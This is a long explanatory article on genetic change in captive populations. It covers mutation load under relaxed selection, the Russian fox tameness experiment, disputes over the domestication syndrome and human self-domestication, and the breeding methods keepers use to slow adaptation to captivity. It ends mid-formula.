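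DNA from endangered birds gives conflicting results. *Genomic exploration of the endangered oriental stork, Ciconia boyciana* reports that wild storks had two copies of a gene-disabling variant at an average of 172 sites, compared with 140 in captive storks. Relaxed selection predicts the opposite, although the captive birds' founders may have carried fewer of these variants. In the Seychelles magpie-robin, harmful variants increased as the population recovered on islands that conservationists keep largely free of predators and competitors. *When birds of a feather flock together* suggests that this intensive management had relaxed selection. Inbreeding would also have exposed more of the birds' harmful variants. Neither study measured how well the birds would survive without help.

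### People with medicine and plentiful food

People in rich countries are also a protected population, though nobody else controls their reproduction. In 1950, the geneticist Hermann Muller raised the possibility of a growing mutation load. Maxwell recounts in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics* that Muller compared harmful variants to the trucks of a delivery firm. A firm that buys two trucks a year and scraps each after three years always has six. If better maintenance keeps each truck running for six years, the fleet grows to twelve. Medicine likewise lets a harmful variant persist for more generations before selection removes it.

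Muller concluded that protecting people from the effects of harmful variants only postpones the deaths and childlessness through which selection removes those variants. As the variants accumulate, more people carry enough of them to fall ill despite treatment, until selection again removes them as fast as mutation adds them. Muller proposed deliberate control over reproduction as a remedy.

James Crow, another geneticist, returned to the question in 1997 and 2000. In *The Origins, Patterns and Implications of Human Spontaneous Mutation*, he thought the harmful mutation rate might be high enough to greatly affect human well-being, but that people could mitigate the effect.

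In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), Michael Lynch, who also built the captive-breeding model, estimated the size of the decline. A newborn has about 100 new mutations. If 1% of them are harmful and each harmful one lowers fitness by 1%, the loss is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1% per generation. Lynch's range for the harmful share is 1% to 10%, so this calculation uses the low end. A less cautious one gives a loss of 5%.

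The figure assumes that selection has stopped completely, which Lynch expects only in the most technologically advanced populations, if anywhere. It also refers to people's condition before treatment. Nobody knows how fitness translates into measures such as running speed or test scores, so a 1% loss of fitness does not imply a 1% drop in either.

As a check, Lynch used an experiment on mice with defective DNA repair. Their mutation rate was 6.7 times the human rate, and over 20 generations the number of offspring per mating fell by 3.35% per generation. Dividing by 6.7 gives a decline of 0.5% per generation for humans. Maxwell objects that the experiment raised the mutation rate instead of relaxing selection. This is only partly right, because the researchers also mated brothers with sisters, which makes selection much less effective. A better objection is that most of the fall came in the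 first six generations, so the 20-generation average may not reflect a steady decline.

### Other estimates

Other calculations from human DNA give higher potential losses than Lynch's. *Fitness Consequences of Advanced Ancestral Age over Three Generations in Humans* counts only mutations that alter a protein, of which each person has about 0.54 new ones. If each lowers fitness by an average of 3%, one of the values the paper cites, they alone would lower fitness by 1.6% per generation. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each person has 2 to 10 new harmful mutations, and in its simulations the average harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.9%. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 1.8% to 9% per generation if selection stopped entirely.

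The mouse experiment with frozen controls gives a much lower figure. Chebib and colleagues scaled their result up for the higher human mutation rate and got 0.38% per generation, or about 3% over 200 years. They expect the true human figure to be lower still. Inbreeding gave their mice two copies of many mutations, but a person usually has only one copy of a new mutation, which might halve the effect. The mouse strain also has unusually active pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places and cause extra mutations.

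The two kinds of estimate probably differ partly because one uses the average effect of a mutation. A few severe mutations account for much of that average, and medicine cannot relax selection against a mutation that kills an embryo. Work on nematode worms supports this. Lines with almost no selection lost about 0.1% of fitness per generation, but the loss nearly disappeared in populations of just ten worms, where selection could still remove the worst mutations. Multiplying the number of mutations by their average effect therefore probably overstates the decline in a population where good medical care only partly relaxes selection.

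Matheson and colleagues also simulated the long-term balance between harmful and helpful mutations in a population of 20,000. Over 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations spread to every member, but so did 6,387 helpful ones, whose much larger effects made up for the damage. Raising the overall mutation rate by 10%, roughly the effect of recent increases in fathers' ages, made the population adapt faster. This is a reasonable answer to worries about older fathers, but not to Lynch's main argument, because the simulations kept selection at full strength throughout.

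### How much selection remains

Many fertilised eggs never become a child, and some fail because of their genes. Van Oosterhout, Marcu and Immler (2022), in *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*, suggest that selection against harmful variants might contribute to the deaths of up to nearly 90% of fertilised eggs. If the true share is anywhere near that, much selection happens before a doctor can help. But many early losses come from errors in chromosome number, and a variant that slightly weakens eyesight or the heart may have no effect on an embryo. Selection before birth therefore removes severe mutations more effectively than the mild ones that worry Lynch.

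Selection also continues through fertility, because people still differ in how many children they have. If poor health makes someone less likely to find a partner or have a child, selection still acts against it. Matheson and colleagues calculate that two people would typically have differed in fitness by 15% to 40% in ancestral conditions, a large difference for selection to act on. Lynch replies that many families in rich countries now have about two children, much like the fruit flies whose family sizes researchers equalised. The people with the most children also don't necessarily carry the fewest harmful variants. Selection certainly continues, but it is unclear how much of it still acts against mildly harmful variants.

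Nobody has shown that the predicted decline is happening. Lynch describes studies that claim a fall in intelligence in Britain and the United States as controversial. Maxwell points out that these studies assume mutation load has an effect and estimate its size, so they are not independent evidence of that effect. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically*, a 2018 reply in a related dispute, reported no known study that had compared harmful variants across successive birth cohorts in one population.

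No decline has been measured in humans, but this is only weak evidence against a small one. In the mice, better conditions hid the genetic loss. Human living conditions have changed far more over the past century, and there are no frozen controls for comparison. Standard measurements of the same traits over several generations, which Lynch has called for, would help, but it would still be hard to separate the effects of genes from those of the environment.

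### Fitness with and without treatment

Maxwell mainly objects that the argument switches between two environments. Type 1 diabetes used to be fatal in childhood. With insulin, people who have it now have nearly as many children as anyone else, so the variants that contribute to it reduce fitness only slightly in a society with insulin. Medicine can make harmful variants more common and still raise the average number of surviving children.

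Muller's forecast of population decline has a similar flaw. He estimated that 2.3 children per couple were the survivors of about three conceptions, and that doubling the mutation load would leave only 1.8, too few to replace the parents. Maxwell, following the geneticist Bruce Wallace, replies that mutation load does not fix family size, especially where people have birth control, because a couple that loses a pregnancy can try again.

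The objection defeats any claim that people are becoming less fit in the conditions they live in, but the risk of dependence on those conditions remains. A hatchery stock can thrive in its tanks and fail in a river, and a population that needs insulin can do well until the supply stops. Lynch adds that cancer and psychiatric illness do harm even when they don't affect how many children people have. This is true, but it concerns suffering and cost rather than fitness.

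Maxwell also argues that any problem is remote. Lynch calculates that if medicine reduced the harm a variant does to fitness from 1% to 0.1%, the variant would eventually become ten times as common, but would take about 700 generations to get halfway there. That is some 14,000 years, and Maxwell reasonably thinks humanity has more urgent problems. But in Lynch's equation, such variants start to accumulate immediately, at 90% of the rate they would with no selection. Over the first two centuries, untreated fitness would fall by nearly as much as it would with no selection, which is about 3% on the mouse figures and 8% on Lynch's.

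Whether a loss of that size matters depends largely on how well treatment keeps up. Maxwell quotes Crow as asking, "Who worries about having to wear spectacles?" Spectacles are cheap and work well, but a growing need for surgery or lifelong drugs would cost more. Lynch expects later generations will have to pay for it.

Genetic screening can reduce some of the worst variants. Lynch also calculated that screening a fifth of the population, and removing a serious disease variant wherever it turned up in that group, would eventually make the variant 21 times rarer. Half of that reduction would take about three generations. Screening does not work for thousands of variants whose individual effects are too small to detect, though gene editing might one day remove those too.

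## Selection for tameness

Fear of people does animals a lot of harm in captivity, unlike the weaknesses that persist under relaxed selection. A captive population can become tamer in three ways. Animals less frightened by captivity may breed better. Keepers may favour animals that are easy to handle without meaning to change the population, or they may deliberately breed from the most docile.

### Fear, convenience and deliberate choice

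Capture, caging and the daily presence of people select against fearful animals without any decision by the keeper. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, reports that few wild-caught animals bred at a research institute in Siberia. Of 50 river otters, only eight, all with weak defensive reactions, contributed to the next generation. Of the wild-caught rats, 14% had offspring that lived to adulthood.

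Early fox farmers had the same problem. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, recount that most captive foxes in nineteenth-century Canada would not breed, and females often ate their young. Two farmers on Prince Edward Island got their first breeding pair in 1883, using large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. A less frightening enclosure lets more fearful animals breed, so it weakens selection for tameness.

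Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for human actions that change a population without anyone intending it (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*). Commercial fox farms, for example, usually get rid of very aggressive animals (*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*). A zoo might do something similar when it sends an antelope elsewhere to breed. If staff choose an animal that walks calmly into the crate over one that throws itself at the fence, only to avoid injuries, they also give the calmer animal the chance to breed.

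Deliberate breeding for docility requires a test of each animal's behaviour and a rule that only the best scorers breed.

The breeder's equation roughly estimates how fast each kind of selection could work. Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to people. The table uses this figure as the heritability and assumes that fearfulness follows a bell curve. It gives change in standard deviations (about two thirds of animals lie within one standard deviation of the average).

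| Selection | Share that breeds | Selection differential | Response per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeper removes the most fearful tenth | 90% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Wild-caught otters, if fear alone decided which bred | 16% | 1.52 | 0.53 |
| Deliberate breeding, as in the Russian fox experiment | 5% of males, 20% of females | 1.73 | 0.61 |

The otter figure is an upper limit, since age and illness must also have affected which animals bred. Even so, the shock of capture could select against fear almost as strongly as a determined breeder. Removing the worst tenth would change a population about nine times more slowly than the fox programme did, but at a constant rate it would still produce a shift of two standard deviations in 30 generations. It is therefore not surprising that King's rats became docile without anyone intending it.

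### The Russian fox experiment

In Novosibirsk in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on tameness. Domestic mammals of different species often have features that are rare in their wild relatives, such as floppy ears, white patches, curled tails and more than one breeding season a year. Belyaev suspected that these were all side effects of selection for tameness. To test this, he started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, and selected only for tameness.

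When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to other pups instead. Staff repeated this test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then graded it. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III. Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

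Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reports that in later years staff typically let no more than 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept the animals' contact with people brief, so that differences in tameness would reflect genes more than experience.

Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts their share at 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

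To separate genes from upbringing, the team crossed foxes that behaved differently, swapped newborns between mothers, and transplanted embryos between calm and hostile females. These experiments produced the 35% estimate. The tame foxes' pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for other foxes, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had just over half the usual level of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, in their blood. By generations 28 to 30, the level had halved again.

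The institute also kept a line of foxes not selected for behaviour and, from the late 1960s, bred another for aggression towards people. All three lines lived on the same farm, so differences in husbandry are unlikely to explain the differences in behaviour. The aggressive line also shows that the farm foxes had heritable variation towards both tameness and aggression.

Geneticists later sequenced ten foxes from each line and found 103 regions of the genome that differed unusually between the lines or had lost an unusual amount of variation within one. Thirty of these overlapped with regions that earlier crosses had linked to behaviour. The gene SorCS1 helps move proteins around in nerve cells, and one version of it had a frequency of 61% in the tame line but did not appear in the aggressive foxes tested. However, in crosses between the two lines, the region around this gene explained less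 than 3% of the variation in how readily foxes kept seeking a person's attention. Tameness in these foxes seems to depend on many genes with small effects, most of which have not become uniform even after 50 generations.

### The foxes' earlier history

Belyaev's experiment began with farmed foxes, although popular accounts often describe it as turning wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. Lord and colleagues trace the founders back to the fur farms of Prince Edward Island, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Photographs from 1922 show unusually friendly foxes. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry, and their descendants became Belyaev's founders. Trut had already acknowledged that the founders were farmed foxes and tamer than wild ones.

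Foxes on the Canadian farms also had several of the traits credited to the experiment. Farmers there deliberately bred foxes with white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. The table gives the trait frequencies that Lord and colleagues collected from the Russian lines.

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | Present on Prince Edward Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
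| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears are too rare in both lines to be good evidence for anything. *The domestication of the larynx*, a 2024 review that supports Belyaev's theory, calls the unusual traits "widespread" in the tame line, but Trut wrote that the frequency of most of them ranged from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand.

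White patches and curled tails need an explanation because they are roughly ten times as common in the tame line. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may be part of how a friendly fox behaves. White patches could have spread by genetic drift, since both lines had small effective population sizes. Trut argues that inbreeding cannot explain the new traits, because the team kept inbreeding low and some of the variants have a visible effect with only one copy. This is a good answer to the claim that inbreeding exposed hidden variants, but a dominant variant can also become common by chance.

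The case that selection for tameness causes white patches would be stronger if the tamest foxes within the tame line had them most often, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing this. In rats that the same institute bred for tameness, white spotting and tameness were inherited separately. Breeding several independent tame lines would also help to rule out drift.

Gleeson and Wilson report a reply from the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who argued that finding domestic traits in the founders cannot disprove a link between those traits and domestication, because fur farming may already have begun to domesticate the foxes. This is a fair point about domestication in general, but it does not support the claim that Belyaev's selection produced the traits, particularly as Canadian farmers had selected some of them for their looks.

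Skull measurements test both ideas. Trut had reported that tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts than unselected ones. In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured the skulls of 30 tame foxes, 23 unselected foxes and 20 wild foxes from the region where the farmed foxes originated. The two farmed groups barely differed in skull shape, but each differed from the wild foxes about three times as much as from the other. Most of the change therefore happened before or outside Belyaev's selection. It may not have been genetic, because the wild foxes had eaten a different diet and most of them died around 1900.

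Heritable tameness can respond quickly to selection, and the history of the foxes does not undermine this finding. Rats from populations that lived near people changed significantly within 13 generations. Bélteky, Agnvall and Jensen (2017), in *Gene expression of behaviorally relevant genes in the cerebral hemisphere*, compared red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, before and after five generations of selection for high or low fear of humans, and found 22 genes whose activity in the brain differed. But the speed of the response depends on the founding animals. Foxes and rats that already tolerated people had plenty of suitable variation, while so few of the otters bred that the institute gave up on them.

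Such selection can also have fairly narrow effects. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion on fur farming, notes that junglefowl bred for low fear were calmer and explored less, but remained just as motivated to perch and dust-bathe. It concludes more generally that domestication tends to change how easily an animal's natural behaviour is triggered, not the behaviour itself.

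### The domestication syndrome

The domestication syndrome is the proposed set of traits that domestic animals share and their wild relatives lack. Besides tameness, it usually includes changes in coat colour, ears, tail and breeding season, a shorter face, and smaller teeth and brain. Biologists do not agree on which traits belong in the set. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications and found no trait that appeared in all of them. According to *The taming of the neural crest*, dogs have the full set, but most domesticated mammals have only part of it.

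In 2014 Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed that the traits share a cause in the neural crest, a group of cells that forms along the back of an early embryo and then spreads through the body. Among other things, these cells become pigment cells, bones at the front of the head, much of the nervous system outside the brain and spinal cord, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline (Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright, 2021, *The neural crest cell hypothesis*).

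According to the hypothesis, keepers select the calmest animals, and some of these are calm because they have genetic variants that reduce the number of neural crest cells or slow their movement. This leaves them with weaker adrenal glands and a milder response to threats. The same shortage of cells leaves patches of skin without pigment cells and makes the jaws smaller.

The foxes offer some support for the hypothesis. Trut describes a variant called Star that delays the arrival of future pigment cells in parts of the embryo's skin by about two days. Some of these cells may then die, leaving a white patch. The hypothesis requires this kind of mechanism, but nobody has shown that Star makes a fox calmer. The tame foxes' lower corticosteroids are not direct support either, because these hormones come from the outer part of the adrenal glands, which does not develop from the neural crest.

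Johnsson and colleagues object that domestic species differ too much for a single cause to explain their traits, that shared traits do not need a shared genetic mechanism, and that the evidence for the neural crest's role is weak. Wilkins and colleagues reply that several domestic species show signs of past selection on neural crest genes. But neural crest cells contribute to so much of the body that selection on almost any feature might leave such signs. Counting these cells in domestic and wild embryos would be a more direct test, and Wilkins and colleagues accept that finding no significant reduction in the domestic embryos would count against their hypothesis.

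Gleeson and Wilson explain the similarities without a common developmental cause. Captivity changes reproduction in similar ways in many species. Males no longer have to fight rivals or attract females, food and predators limit breeding less than they did, and mothers face different stresses. Similar selection could then produce similar bodies through different genes. This fits the fox skulls, which had changed about as much in unselected farm foxes as in tame ones. It also resembles what may have happened to male salmon in hatcheries where staff choose the pairs. However, the explanation is hard to refute because it allows each species to respond differently.

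The dispute is partly about definitions. Lord and colleagues count a trait as part of the domestication syndrome only if selection for tameness causes it to spread. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to their paper, calls these criteria too restrictive because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that tameness is the only trait all domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it by definition. The sceptics have the better case that no fixed set of traits accompanies tameness. Whether domestication makes certain traits more likely remains open.

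### Brain size

Many comparisons have found that domestic animals have smaller brains than wild ones, but some used the wrong wild animals. Lord and colleagues point out that researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and sheep with a species that split from their ancestors more than a million years ago. Dogs of average size do not differ significantly from modern wolves in brain size relative to skull size.

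The evidence that domestication reduces brain size is stronger for pigs. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reports from 92 skulls that pigs have brains 18% smaller than those of wild boar, not 30% to 40% smaller as earlier work suggested. A smaller brain does not necessarily make an animal less capable, and the fur-farming opinion concludes that domestication has changed cognitive abilities only marginally.

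The foxes do not show a simple link between tameness and smaller brains. Kistner and colleagues found that wild foxes had about 7% more braincase volume, relative to skull size, than either farmed group. But Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021) reports that brain scans by the neuroscientist Erin Hecht and colleagues showed larger brains in both the tame and the aggressive foxes than in the unselected line. Many of the same regions had grown in both. Docility itself cannot explain this growth, because it also occurred in foxes bred for aggression.

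Captivity can also affect brains within a lifetime. *The endangered brain* cites smaller brains in captive guppies and steelhead. It also cites stripe-faced dunnarts, small Australian marsupials whose brains had not shrunk after two to seven generations in a colony that was probably stimulating. The pig study found slightly larger brains in wild-born boar raised in captivity, perhaps because they ate well.

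If smaller brains are an adaptation to captivity, brains might become larger again in feral populations, which descend from domestic animals that returned to the wild. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023) report this in American mink in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*. The brains of feral pigs in Australia have instead become even smaller, possibly because of drought and scarce food. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that many studies found no recovery in brain size, but that dingoes, which have lived wild for thousands of years, have larger brains than dogs of similar size.

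The review suggests that recovery may fail because too little time has passed or because the necessary genetic variation has been lost. Mink farming is much more recent than pig farming, so escaped mink may have kept more of the variants that wild mink need.

### The human self-domestication hypothesis

Humans also have some of the traits on the domestication list. The anthropologist Franz Boas was the first to call people "self-domesticated", according to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. Darwin and later biologists dismissed such ideas because the criteria were vague and nobody could say who or what had done the selecting.

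The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or provocation, from planned aggression. Compared with other primates, people rarely attack each other on impulse, but they are very good at organised violence. Wrangham suggests that once our ancestors could conspire, they could kill a violent bully in their group with little risk to themselves. Over many generations, quick-tempered men would have left fewer children.

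The anthropologist Brian Hare puts more emphasis on the advantages of friendliness, and argues that selection for cooperation within groups dominated late human evolution. Both his account and Wrangham's predict a less reactive temperament, but only Wrangham's requires frequent killing.

The skeletal evidence comes from comparing our species with earlier humans. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) lists a lighter body, a shorter face, smaller teeth, a smaller braincase and less difference between the sexes. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham dates the relevant change to the last 300,000 years, because other human species did not develop the same anatomy.

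The genetic evidence is more indirect. Gleeson and Wilson cite studies that found changes in neural crest genes in both modern and archaic humans. *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication* draws on Williams-Beuren syndrome, which it describes as a kind of "hyperdomestication". People with the syndrome are unusually sociable because they are missing a stretch of DNA. Dogs also differ from wolves in variants near the matching stretch. In the fox experiment, however, a region containing one of the genes concerned has become nearly uniform in the aggressive line, which suggests that the gene has a role in social behaviour but not specifically in friendliness.

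The weakest step is inferring temperament from bones. Tame foxes differ enormously from unselected ones in behaviour but hardly at all in their skulls, so Kistner and colleagues conclude that skull shape does not reliably indicate a marked increase in docility. Human faces and teeth could have become smaller for other reasons, such as softer, cooked food. Wrangham acknowledges that the syndrome's make-up is unpredictable and its mechanism uncertain, and that the human traits might be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression.

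*Human Social Evolution* contrasts self-domestication with another possible explanation for people's calm behaviour, that our ancestors evolved greater self-control. A person with good self-control may feel as much anger as anyone else but not act on it, whereas a tame fox seems to feel less fear. Comparing more species might help to decide between the explanations, but few are available. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* notes that, besides humans, researchers had described only bonobos as self-domesticated, and proposes adding elephants.

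If the hypothesis is right, humans have already evolved towards docility without a keeper, but we could infer little from this about how fast they could do so again. At 25 to 30 years per generation, 300,000 years is 10,000 to 12,000 generations. A shift of three standard deviations would need an average of only about 0.0003 standard deviations per generation, some 2,000 times slower than the calculated rate for the foxes. Past selection might have used up much of the variation in reactive aggression, or left people, like the farm foxes, well prepared for further change.

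People could evolve towards docility even if the hypothesis is wrong. By the breeder's equation, temperament would only have to be partly heritable and calmer people have more children. If temperament were as heritable as in the foxes and selection equally strict, average temperament would shift by about six standard deviations in ten generations, or 250 to 300 years for humans. Under milder selection, such as preventing the most aggressive tenth of people from having children, the same shift would take more than 2,000 years.

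Less reactive aggression would not necessarily make people obedient. In Wrangham's account, patient and cooperative people planned together to kill the bullies. People who rarely lose their tempers could still organise a rebellion, so a keeper who wanted obedience would also have to select for something else.

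## How keepers slow, stop or reverse the change

Frankham's formula for cumulative adaptation suggests that keepers can limit it by reducing the number of generations in captivity, weakening selection there, or reducing the genetic variation that selection acts on. They can also bring in genes from the wild, which the formula leaves out.

### Fewer generations in captivity

Returning a species to the wild after only a few generations in captivity leaves little time for it to adapt to captivity. Frankham calls this highly effective but impractical for most animals, and a species whose habitat is gone has nowhere to return to. As an example of the harm that delay can do, Williams and Hoffman cite a study of Mallorcan midwife toads whose defences against predators developed more slowly, and less fully, after 9 to 12 generations in captivity.

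If a species has to stay in captivity, its keepers can lengthen each generation by breeding the animals later. Raising the average age at which parents have young from 5 to 10 years cuts the number of generations in a century from 20 to 10. With a first-generation response of 3% and an effective population size of 100, the formula gives 57% adaptation after 20 generations and 29% after 10. Williams and Hoffman describe the effect of the number of generations as exponential, but in the formula it is roughly proportional. Later breeding also slows genetic drift, for the same reason.

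Zoos usually delay breeding with contraceptives, since keeping the sexes apart takes more space and can make social animals stressed or aggressive. Williams and Hoffman found studies showing that contraception worked in 55 captive mammals, but studies had shown fertility returning in only 19 of them. Hoofed animals mostly tolerate the drugs, while carnivores can develop diseases of the reproductive organs. White rhinos and African elephants can develop such diseases even without contraceptives if they go too long without breeding. Small cats have too few fertile years to wait, and any programme that delays breeding too long could lose an animal's genes.

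### Enclosures closer to the wild

A more natural enclosure should favor traits closer to those favored in the wild. Williams and Hoffman found only two studies that looked for a genetic benefit. In one, the captive populations of the Socorro isopod, a small crustacean, that lived in the most natural surroundings had changed least in both genes and body shape. In the other, red junglefowl from a flock used to human handling were less fearful than birds from a flock kept away from people. The two flocks had different genetic backgrounds, so they may have differed from the start.

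The method is limited because, as Frankham points out, captive breeding succeeds by removing predators, reducing disease and making life easy. Herons at a hatchery would keep selecting for cautious fish, but they would also eat fish the hatchery is trying to save. Williams and Hoffman recommend natural light and temperature cycles for small species, without predators or drought. That might reduce selection for life in a cage, but much of the selection that operates in the wild would stay relaxed.

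### Equal family sizes

Keepers can also control how many young each pair contributes to the next generation. Suppose four pairs each have 12 young, and a gene variant makes its carriers calm. Suppose also that two thirds of calm young survive in captivity, compared with one third of nervous ones.

| Pair | Calm young born | Nervous young born | Calm survivors | Nervous survivors | Calm young among three kept |
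|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Half the young are calm at birth. Of the 24 survivors, 16 are calm, so if the keeper picks breeders from them at random, on average 67% will be calm. If the keeper instead picks three survivors at random from each family, on average 7 of the 12 breeders, or 58%, will be calm. This stops selection between families, because pair A no longer supplies more breeders than pair B by having twice as many survivors. Selection continues within families C and D, where calm young still outlive their nervous siblings. The share of calm animals therefore rises half as much as it would if the keeper ignored family when picking.

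The same halving applies more generally, because about half the additive variation in a randomly mating population lies between families and half within them. *Delay of adaptation to captive breeding by equalizing family size* (Allendorf, 1993) modelled the effect for a single gene. The model starts with a variant at a frequency of 1%, about the lowest a small group of founders can carry, and lets selection act only among siblings.

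Keepers have to equalise families after most of the deaths have occurred. In the example, the families were already equal at birth, with 12 young each, and that did nothing to stop selection. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* notes that for some species it is easiest to equalise families very early in life, but waiting means raising many animals that keepers will not breed from. Keepers can kill the surplus, but many people object to this, particularly for large and popular species.

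Frankham, Manning and colleagues (2000), in *Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?*, tested the method on fruit flies. They kept flies uncrowded for 25 generations on food containing copper sulphate, with either equal or variable family sizes. On that food, the flies with variable families then produced 17.5% more offspring per pair than the population they came from. Those with equal families produced 8.8% more, so equalizing family sizes had halved the adaptation, as predicted.

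The researchers then tested both groups in simulated wild conditions, with crowding, competition and no copper. The flies with variable family sizes were 43% less fit than the original population, and those with equal family sizes were 38% less fit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Equalizing family sizes had slowed adaptation to captivity but did not measurably reduce the loss of fitness in simulated wild conditions.

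If adaptation to the copper food had caused the whole loss, halving the adaptation should have cut the loss to around 22%. Something else must have caused much of the loss. Relaxed selection is a good candidate, because neither group had to compete for food during the 25 generations. Equalizing family sizes would not prevent relaxed selection and could make it worse, since it also protects families with many harmful variants.

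### Breeding the least related animals

Most managed zoo programmes choose parents by mean kinship. The kinship of two animals is the inbreeding coefficient their offspring would have, and an animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with the whole population. An animal with a low value carries founders' genes that few others have, so the coordinator gives it priority for breeding. Frankham notes that this equalises family sizes, either at once or within a few generations. Choosing parents this way should therefore slow adaptation too.

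Breeding by mean kinship did not slow adaptation in white-footed mice that researchers bred in captivity for 18 generations. According to *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, the populations managed this way kept more genetic variation than randomly bred ones, with effective sizes of 37 and 44 compared with about 28, but they adapted at least as fast. Under both systems, the share of pairs that bred rose from less than half in the first generation to more than 80% by the ninth.

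The early failures probably explain why. When half the pairs leave no young, selection between families remains strong even if the keeper chose the pairs carefully. The same thing may have happened to houbara bustards. Sauve cites a study that found evolutionary change in their sperm and egg production, courtship displays and weight over five generations, even though keepers managed them by mean kinship.

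Deliberately selecting against the effects of captivity can harm a population. In the two mouse populations bred to reduce repetitive behaviours, the researchers chose the animals that spent the least time gnawing the bars or backflipping off the cage roof. By the sixth generation, the flips had nearly disappeared, but breeding success had also fallen sharply. One population died out after nine generations. Mothers that flipped more had more and heavier young, and flipping increased in the populations where nobody selected against it.

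Equalising family sizes halved adaptation to captivity in the flies, so Williams and Hoffman go a little too far in concluding that breeding strategies have no role in reducing it. But nobody has demonstrated a benefit after release, except in computer simulations. In Frankham's fly experiments, neither minimising kinship nor balancing the founders' contributions improved fitness in simulated wild conditions. The best reason to manage kinship is still to preserve variation and avoid inbreeding.

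### Splitting the population and crossing the parts

Zoos often move animals between sites so that a species breeds as one large population. Frankham suggests instead splitting the species into smaller populations and crossing them before release. Genetic drift leaves each small population with little variation for selection to act on, which slows adaptation to captivity. Because different populations lose different variants, crossing them can restore some of what each has lost.

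Splitting a captive population into small groups and later pooling them can preserve more variation than keeping one large population, while each group adapts less to captivity. After 50 generations, a population with an effective size of 100 keeps 78% of its original variation. Four populations with effective sizes of 25 keep only 36% each, but pooling them recovers about 84% if they started out unrelated. With a first-generation response of 3%, the formula gives 133% adaptation in the large population and 95% in each small one.

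Frankham's team tested this on flies for 50 generations. They compared, for example, one population of effective size 100 with two of 50 and four of 25. They pooled the small populations and let them mate at random for 8 to 10 generations before measuring fitness. In every comparison, the pooled flies did better in simulated wild conditions than the single large population, and they usually did better still when they came from more, smaller populations. The delay before measuring makes the result more convincing, because the first offspring of a cross between inbred lines can be healthier than later generations.

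The main drawback of splitting a population is severe inbreeding in the small groups. The calculation also assumes that none of them dies out. Flies can lose many offspring and recover, but a group of a dozen tamarins could disappear after two bad seasons. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* warns that some methods for limiting adaptation conflict with recommendations for preserving diversity. Splitting is the clearest example for as long as the groups are kept separate.

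Moving one animal between populations every one or two generations is a common compromise. It limits inbreeding without merging the populations, and it costs less and spreads less disease than frequent transfers. Evidence from endangered species is limited. Williams and Hoffman found seven studies of divided captive populations, including one of a cichlid fish from Lake Victoria. After five generations, each group of cichlids had lost genetic diversity, but the groups together had about as much as the founders. Serious inbreeding would take longer than five generations to appear.

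### Wild animals and hatchery broodstock

Adding wild animals to a captive population replaces some of the gene variants that captivity has favoured. Most programmes do this early and then stop, although wild animals change a captive population more once it has diverged from the wild. Williams and Hoffman cite studbooks for 148 rare species, only 4 of which received wild animals in 2005 and 2006. Trade rules restrict imports, and taking animals from a dying wild population can wipe it out.

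Salmon hatcheries are better placed, because wild fish often return to the same river. Managers there use a measure called the proportionate natural influence, or PNI:

PNI = pNOB / (pNOB + pHOS)

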